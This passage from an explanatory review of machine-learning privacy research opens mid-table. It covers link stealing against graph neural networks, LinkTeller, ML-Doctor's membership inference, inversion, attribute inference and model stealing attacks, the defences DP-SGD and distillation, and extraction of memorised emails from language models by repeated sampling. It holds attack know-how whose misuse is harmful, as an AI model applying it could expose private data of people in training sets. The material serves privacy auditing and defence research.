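| 2 | yes | no | no | 0.878 | not stated |
| 3 | no | yes | no | 0.973 | 0.882 |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | 0.967 | 0.741 |
| 5 | yes | no | yes | 0.969 | 0.685 |
| 6 | yes | yes | no | 0.981 | 0.891 |
| 7 | yes | yes | yes | 0.977 | 0.698 |

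Attack 0 measures only how far apart two nodes' posteriors are. Of the eight distance measures tested, one minus the correlation between the two lists of probabilities worked best. Attack 2 can compare posteriors as well as attributes, so its lower score on Citeseer presumably comes from comparing attributes alone.

Known links help most, because the attacker can use them as labelled examples to train a classifier. Attack 6, which uses attributes as well as known links, had an AUC above 0.95 on all of the eight datasets except ENZYMES.

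Adding a shadow dataset to known links lowered the score, most clearly on ENZYMES, where Attack 7 did much worse than Attack 6. Two datasets usually have different numbers of classes, so their posteriors have different lengths. To train one attack model on both, He and colleagues had to leave out the class-by-class comparisons of two nodes' posteriors, which were the most useful input to Attack 3, and kept summaries such as distance and entropy. An attacker who already knows some of the links can ignore the shadow dataset.

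He and colleagues also tested a defence that returns only the two largest posteriors for each node. Attack 3's AUC fell from 0.961 to 0.855 on AIDS, a chemical dataset. It fell less on two citation networks, from 0.973 to 0.958 on Citeseer and by 0.001 on Pubmed.

### From balanced pairs to a real graph

These tests used equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs. An attacker who wants a list of links needs a threshold, and the precision at that threshold depends on the ratio of linked to unlinked pairs. He and colleagues set one for Attack 0 by grouping the distances into two clusters and treating pairs in the cluster with smaller distances as linked. On Citeseer, this gave a precision of 0.788 and a recall of 0.991, which implies that the attack wrongly flagged about 27% of the unlinked pairs.

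The standard version of Citeseer has 3,327 nodes and 4,732 links, so about 0.086% of its 5.53 million possible pairs are linked. The same threshold applied to all of these pairs would find about 4,690 links and wrongly flag about 1.47 million other pairs. Its precision would be 0.3%, or one real link in every 315 flagged pairs. Pubmed is sparser, with 19,717 nodes and 44,324 links, and the threshold for that dataset would have a precision of about 0.05%.

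An attacker could do better by flagging only the closest pairs. *Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks* (Fu, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested this on groups of 100 connected nodes, with an attacker who knew how many links each group contained and chose that many pairs. On Cora, a citation network, about 44% of the pairs chosen by posterior similarity were real links. But using such groups makes the task easier, because 100 connected nodes must have at least 99 links among their 4,950 pairs. At least 2% of the pairs were therefore linked, more than 20 times the share in Citeseer as a whole.

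As with membership inference, the low precision matters less to an attacker who already has reason to suspect a particular connection.

### How much the attributes give away

Some links are easy to guess without the model, because papers on the same subject often cite each other and friends often have similar interests. Xinlei He and colleagues found that comparing nodes' attributes directly predicted links better than comparing their posteriors on all five chemical datasets and one of the citation networks.

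*Link Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2024), also from Zhang's group, measured what the model adds. An inductive GNN can classify nodes that were not in its training graph, so the user has to supply a node's attributes and any known neighbours with each query. In the hardest setting, the attacker knows no links and submits each node alone. The table gives the AUC for inferring links in the training graph, again with equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs.

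| Dataset | Attributes only | Posteriors only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (citations) | 0.748 | 0.859 | 0.876 |
| Pubmed (citations) | 0.876 | 0.768 | 0.889 |
| DBLP (citations) | 0.692 | 0.781 | 0.834 |
| Photo (products bought together) | 0.813 | 0.877 | 0.892 |
| CS (products bought together) | 0.821 | 0.817 | 0.869 |
| LastFM (social network) | 0.798 | 0.850 | 0.883 |

The gain from adding posteriors to attributes ranges from 0.013 on Pubmed to 0.142 on DBLP. This gain measures the harm from releasing the model better than the score for posteriors alone does, because an attacker who has the attributes could already guess some links without the model.

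Even the gain may overstate how much the model has memorized about its links. The target has learned which attributes indicate which class, and two nodes in the same class are more likely to be linked. An attacker who had labels for some nodes could learn much of this without the target by training an ordinary classifier on the attributes. For some of their attacks, He and colleagues built such a reference model, but the attribute-only attack in the table does not include one. Recovering links between nodes with unlike attributes is stronger evidence of a leak, and Wu, He and colleagues found that posteriors exposed many such links that the attribute-only attack missed.

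Returning only the predicted class did little to stop these attacks. The AUC fell by at most 5.8% on DBLP and Pubmed and hardly changed on the other datasets, because linked nodes often have the same class.

### LinkTeller and the influence of one node on another

*LinkTeller* (Wu, Long and colleagues, 2021) instead compares outputs before and after the attacker slightly changes one node's attributes, to see which other nodes' posteriors change. In a graph convolutional network with k layers, a node has no influence on nodes more than k steps away, and its influence is usually strongest on its direct neighbours. The attacker repeats this for every node, ranks all pairs by influence and labels the top ones as linked, using an estimate of the graph's density to decide how many to label.

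The LinkTeller paper tested its attack at the graph's real density instead of on equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs. One model predicted whether Twitch streamers use explicit language, using a graph whose links were friendships. Among 500 randomly chosen Russian users, LinkTeller found 78.5% of the friendships with a precision of 71.8%, while the attack that compares posteriors found almost none. When the attacker guessed four times the true density, LinkTeller found 98.1% of the friendships, but its precision fell to 22.5%.

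LinkTeller needs more access than the earlier attacks. The model's owner must hold the full graph and apply it to every query, and the attacker must be able to submit the same nodes many times with small changes. The owner could watch for such queries or limit their number.

Differential privacy can also protect individual links. Wu, Long and colleagues proved that it limits the precision of any link stealing attack to e^ε times the share of node pairs that are linked. If 1% of pairs are linked and ε is 0.69, precision cannot exceed 2%. But the limit rises quickly with ε, and at ε = 7 it is about 94% for a graph as sparse as Citeseer, which is almost no protection.

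Fu, Hong and colleagues tested six such defences at ε = 7. Without a defence, an influence-based attack recovered every link in their 100-node groups on three datasets. EdgeRand, which randomly adds and removes links before training, barely helped. On Cora, the overlap between the real and inferred links was still 96%, while the model's accuracy fell from 83% to 74%. GAP, which adds noise when the model combines neighbours' values, cut the overlap to 1.5% but also reduced accuracy to 59%.

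Their own defence, Private Graph Reconstruction, trains the model on a substitute graph with the same nodes but none of the real links. It adds artificial links one at a time, choosing each so that the new model's predictions stay close to the original's. This greatly reduced the leak and lowered accuracy by at most 0.1%. An attacker who knew about the defence could infer the artificial links and rule them out, but this weakened the protection by at most 0.4%. The defence has no mathematical guarantee, so they also built a version that adds differential privacy for individual links.

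## ML-Doctor and the testing of models for privacy leaks

ML-Leaks, Updates-Leak and the link stealing paper each dealt with one kind of leak. *ML-Doctor* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2021), presented at USENIX Security in 2022, combined ten attacks in one program. A model's owner supplies the model and its training data, and the program runs the attacks and scores the results. The program covers only image classifiers, so it does not test for link stealing.

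### Four types of attack

Four of the ten attacks are forms of membership inference. Two need only black-box access and reuse the one-shadow-model attack from ML-Leaks, but give the attack model an extra input indicating whether the target classified the record correctly. The other two use white-box access to add more inputs, such as the gradients, which measure how the target's error on the record would change with each parameter.

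Model inversion reconstructs what a class looks like. In the simpler of two versions, the attacker starts with random noise and adjusts it until the target model's posterior for the chosen class exceeds 0.999. The attacker needs the model's parameters to calculate which adjustments raise the posterior. In the other version, the attacker trains a generative adversarial network on a shadow dataset and searches only the images its generator can produce, so the results look more realistic.

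Attribute inference predicts a trait that the target model was not trained to predict. The attacker runs a photograph through the model, reads the values in its second-to-last layer and passes them to a separate classifier. This attack inferred gender with an accuracy of about 0.80 from a model that predicts race.

In model stealing, the attacker builds a copy of the target by querying it with their own images and training a new model to reproduce its posteriors. The usual score is agreement, the share of unseen images for which the copy and the target predict the same class.

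| Attacker's data | Black-box access | White-box access |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the training data | membership inference, model stealing | membership inference, attribute inference |
| Shadow dataset | membership inference, model stealing | membership inference, attribute inference, model inversion |
| None | not tested | model inversion |

Membership inference is the only one of the four types that tests what a model reveals about a particular training record. Liu and colleagues scored the more realistic inversion attack by whether a separate classifier assigned its images to the right class. On UTKFace, a dataset of faces in which the classes were four races, the classifier's accuracy reached 0.912 for one model. But any realistic face of the right race could count as a success, so the score does not show that the attack recovered anyone's photograph. The researchers tested attribute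 inference on photographs from outside the training data, so it measures what a model's internal values reveal about the person in the input, whether or not the model trained on that person.

### Twenty image classifiers

Liu and colleagues trained five architectures on each of four datasets. They split each dataset into four equal parts, one to train the target model, one to test it and two for the attacker. All 20 models had a training accuracy of 1.000, so a model's overfitting level was one minus its test accuracy.

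The table orders the datasets by overfitting level. The attack scores are for a black-box attacker who has a shadow dataset and targets SimpleCNN, the smallest architecture.

| Dataset | Training images | Test accuracy, all five models | Membership inference accuracy | Stealing agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST (clothing) | 17,500 | 0.88–0.92 | 0.559 | 0.932 |
| UTKFace (faces, by race) | 5,503 | 0.79–0.85 | 0.626 | 0.907 |
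| CelebA (faces, by expression and make-up) | about 50,650 | 0.68–0.74 | 0.645 | 0.803 |
| STL10 (animals and vehicles) | 3,250 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.774 | 0.663 |

Membership inference worked better on more complex datasets, while model stealing worked worse. For ResNet18, a larger architecture, stealing agreement was 0.927 on FMNIST and 0.524 on STL10, while membership inference was 68% more accurate on STL10 than on FMNIST. Across all 20 models, the correlation between the two attacks' success was −0.821.

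Liu and colleagues attribute both trends to overfitting. Overfitting helps membership inference, but it also makes a model's predictions depend heavily on its training images. An attacker usually does not have those images, so a copy trained on other images behaves differently. If this is right, defences that reduce overfitting, such as the dropout proposed in ML-Leaks, protect members but make the model easier to steal.

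### Overfitting or the choice of datasets

The evidence for this trade-off is weaker than one would expect from 20 models. Overfitting levels ranged from 0.08 to 0.12 on FMNIST, 0.15 to 0.21 on UTKFace, 0.26 to 0.32 on CelebA and 0.41 to 0.48 on STL10. These ranges do not overlap, so other differences between the datasets could produce the same correlation.

Even without overfitting, STL10 models may have been harder to copy than FMNIST models because the attacker had fewer images for querying them (3,250 compared with 17,500). The amount of data cannot be the whole explanation, though, because CelebA supplied the most images and its models were still harder to copy than FMNIST's.

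Differences between datasets are large enough to produce the correlation. The four SimpleCNN results in the table alone have a correlation of −0.96. If the study effectively had only four independent observations, a correlation of 0.82 or stronger, positive or negative, would occur by chance about 18% of the time. *Holistic Risk Assessment of Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (Yang, 2022) found the same negative relationship with 12 models, but on the same four datasets.

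A better test is to vary overfitting within one dataset. Liu and colleagues did this with UTKFace and CelebA by changing how long they trained the models. As training increased from 10 to 100 passes over the data, membership inference became more effective and model stealing less effective, as the overfitting explanation predicts.

In *SecurityNet*, a larger study from the same group, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) collected 910 image classifiers that other people had trained and published. They ran the stealing attack on 389 of these, all trained for good performance on their tasks. Within a dataset, the more accurate models were harder to steal, whereas in ML-Doctor they were easier to steal. The correlations in *SecurityNet* ranged from −0.60 on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, to −0.87 on CIFAR-100.

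Comparing datasets shows the same pattern as in ML-Doctor. On average, stolen copies had 80% of the target's accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 50% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Simple datasets can therefore make stealing easier even though, within each dataset, better models are harder to steal. A correlation across four datasets cannot separate the effect of dataset simplicity from that of model quality.

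Zhang and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how carefully the models were trained. Among poorly performing CIFAR-10 models from security research, the more accurate ones did tend to be easier to steal. But the team used the same small architecture for nearly all its copies, and some accurate targets may have been harder to copy because they were much larger.

SecurityNet also reports less alarming results for membership inference. On the CIFAR-10 and SVHN models, the best attack had an average AUC of about 0.565, even though the attacker already had some of the training data. But the AUC was above 0.8 on nearly all the models that distinguished 200 bird species. The correlation between overfitting level and attack success was only 0.20 within CIFAR-10 and 0.25 within ImageNet.

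### DP-SGD and knowledge distillation

ML-Doctor also tests two defences. In ordinary training, each record produces a gradient, g, that determines how it pushes the parameters. DP-SGD first limits the gradient's length to a fixed value C by replacing g with

g / max(1, ‖g‖/C),

and then adds random noise in proportion to C. No record can push the parameters by more than C in one step, and the noise hides pushes of that size. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of outcomes T, the training procedure A then satisfies

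Pr[A(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε Pr[A(D′) ∈ T] + δ,

where δ is a small allowance for failure, here 0.00001. Liu and colleagues used values of ε between 5 and 10. The table gives their results for SimpleCNN at the first of two noise settings, with a white-box attacker for membership inference and a black-box attacker for stealing.

| Dataset | ε | Membership inference accuracy | Stealing agreement | Target's test accuracy |
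|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 5.1 | 0.721 → 0.500 | 0.803 → 0.903 | 0.706 → 0.654 |
| FMNIST | 8.4 | 0.580 → 0.500 | 0.932 → 0.928 | 0.903 → 0.830 |
| STL10 | 8.8 | 0.823 → 0.538 | 0.663 → 0.501 | 0.516 → 0.347 |
| UTKFace | 9.6 | 0.660 → 0.504 | 0.907 → 0.845 | 0.818 → 0.698 |

(The paper's text gives the UTKFace accuracies as STL10's, but its results table lists them under UTKFace.)

DP-SGD reduced membership inference to guessing, or close to it, on every dataset. Liu and colleagues describe the harm to the models as generally small, but the STL10 model lost a third of its accuracy. Model stealing became easier only on CelebA. If overfitting were the main obstacle to stealing, a defence that stops a model from fitting individual records should have made stealing easier on the other datasets too.

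With DP-SGD, the attribute inference score on CelebA fell only from 0.764 to 0.732. DP-SGD limits what a model learns from any one record, but attribute inference and model stealing rely on patterns that thousands of records share, and the model needs those patterns to be useful.

In knowledge distillation, the owner trains a smaller model on the original model's posteriors and the true labels, then releases the smaller model. Liu and colleagues expected the smaller model to retain less about individual records because it has less capacity. They distilled VGG19, which has 16 convolutional layers, into a network with eight. On STL10, black-box membership inference fell from 0.682 to 0.616, while the model's accuracy stayed at about 0.59. On UTKFace, the model's accuracy fell only from 0.834 to 0.823. Distillation reduced accuracy much less than DP-SGD did, but it also removed much less of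 the membership leak and had little effect on the other attacks. Liu and colleagues tested the two defences on different architectures, so the results are not directly comparable.

### ML-Doctor and later audit tools

The public code for *ML-Doctor* is a demonstration that runs the four attack types on the paper's four datasets. Its licence allows only non-commercial use. *ML-Doctor*'s documented influence is mainly on how researchers organise and compare tests for privacy leaks.

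Much of that influence is within Zhang's group. *Membership-Doctor* (2022) applies the same approach to membership inference alone. It found that a measure of distance between probability distributions predicted attack success better than the level of overfitting. Data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of each image, reduced the leak and made models more accurate. CoAT, a later toolkit inspired by ML-Doctor, combines attacks instead of running them separately.

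In *Amulet*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), who are outside the group, call ML-Doctor the most comprehensive of the privacy-focused libraries. Their library also covers security and fairness, and tests whether a defence against one risk makes another worse. For membership inference, it uses LiRA and reports the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%, whereas ML-Doctor's main results are average scores, which Carlini and colleagues had criticised.

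Melis, Grange and colleagues (2025) cite ML-Doctor in *PrivacyGuard*, their paper on an audit tool from Meta, but point out that ML-Doctor does not estimate ε. PrivacyGuard also uses LiRA, along with a newer attack, RMIA. Both tools take their membership attacks from other researchers, though their papers cite ML-Doctor as earlier work.

Before ML-Doctor, *ML Privacy Meter* (2020) offered companies auditing by membership inference to help them comply with data protection law. It also proposed choosing ε by measuring the attack's success at each value, which lets a model's owner add less noise than the mathematical guarantee alone would suggest. But the owner then relies on the test for protection that the guarantee no longer provides.

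### What a passed test shows

An attack that succeeds proves that a model leaks at least a certain amount. Rearranging the limit that differential privacy sets on an attack's true-positive rate, with the allowance δ included, turns the attack's result into a minimum value of ε:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

Melis and colleagues applied this to a CIFAR-10 classifier, using LiRA with seven shadow models. When they set the attack to find 1% of members, it implied an ε of at least 2.37, meaning it flagged members about 11 times as often as non-members. A version of LiRA that needs less computation, whose shadow models never train on the records under test, gave 1.11 for the same target, so an auditor who ran only that version would have reported less than half the leak. RMIA gave a 95% interval of −0.75 to 1.76, which is too wide to show any leak.

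In *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*, the paper that introduced CoAT, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) give a more extreme case. They attacked a ResNet18 model that classified photographs of places. A white-box attack that already knew some of the members had an AUC of 0.570 and found 0.1% of the other members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which is no better than guessing. They then gave the attack one more input, the size of the change needed to alter the model's prediction. The AUC rose to 0.777, and the attack found 49% of members at the same false-positive rate, a leak that a test using only the first attack would have mostly missed.

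A failed attack therefore gives no upper limit on the leak. Differential privacy gives a limit that holds for every possible attack and every record, but it can be very loose. Membership inference did no better than guessing on the CelebA model with an ε of 5.1. That guarantee alone would still allow an attack to find 17% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, or to be right 99% of the time on an even mixture of members and non-members. The true leak could lie anywhere between the attack's result and this limit.

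Attack tests and privacy guarantees complement each other. A guarantee holds only if the software implements it correctly, and an attack that exceeds the guaranteed limit reveals an implementation mistake. The guarantee also concerns individual records, so it does not rule out model stealing or attribute inference.

Tests can also overstate the danger. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* argues that these attacks are a weak threat under realistic conditions, and that using them to measure privacy risk leads owners to adopt stronger defences than they need, which reduces accuracy. A high audit score shows that the model retains information about its training records, but the owner still has to judge who could extract it.

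Training many shadow models is impractical when each takes a lot of compute, so PrivacyGuard includes an audit that needs only one training run. The auditor prepares test records, tosses a coin to decide whether each one goes into the training data, and then uses the trained model to guess which ones were included. If δ is zero, the probability that a guess is right is at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 73% at ε = 1. An auditor who got 90 out of 100 guesses right would have strong evidence that ε is higher than 1.

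### Membership inference on language models

Membership inference is harder on large language models because they are trained on enormous collections of text, often only a few times on each passage, and outsiders cannot afford to train comparable shadow models. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that existing attacks barely beat guessing in most settings. Some apparent successes came from tests where the non-members dated from a later period than the members, so the attack could tell them apart by recognising newer text.

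Zhang's group also studied in-context learning, in which a user or company puts a few worked examples in the prompt and the model follows their pattern without any change to its parameters. *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning* (2024) presents attacks designed to determine whether a given record is among those examples, using only the text that the model generates. The examples are a much easier target than the training data because there are only a few of them and the model processes them again with every query.

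Auditors can also check whether a language model reproduces its training text. Melis and colleagues took 10,000 emails from the Enron collection and gave the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of each to Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. When the model always chose the most likely next token, it reproduced the following 50 tokens exactly for 4.5% of the emails.

Most chatbots choose tokens partly at random, so a user who fails once can try again. If the chance of reproducing a passage in one attempt is q, the chance of doing so at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^n. With random selection from the 40 most likely tokens, q was above 50% for only 1.4% of the emails but above 1% for 6.8%. A user who tried 69 times would have at least an even chance of extracting any given email in the larger group.

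Exact reproduction of a long, unusual passage is strong evidence that the passage was in the training data, although it does not show which copy the developer used. A membership score is harder to use as proof, because the accuser has to show how often the test would flag the document if the model had never trained on it. That requires very similar documents that the model did not train on. Text written after training ended was certainly not in the training data, but it may differ from the document in subject and style.

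An author can prepare for this by generating 1,000 random strings, publishing one at random in the document and keeping the other 999 secret. A model that was not trained on the published string has a one in a thousand chance of assigning it a higher probability than all the others. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, and it fails if the model has not memorised the string.
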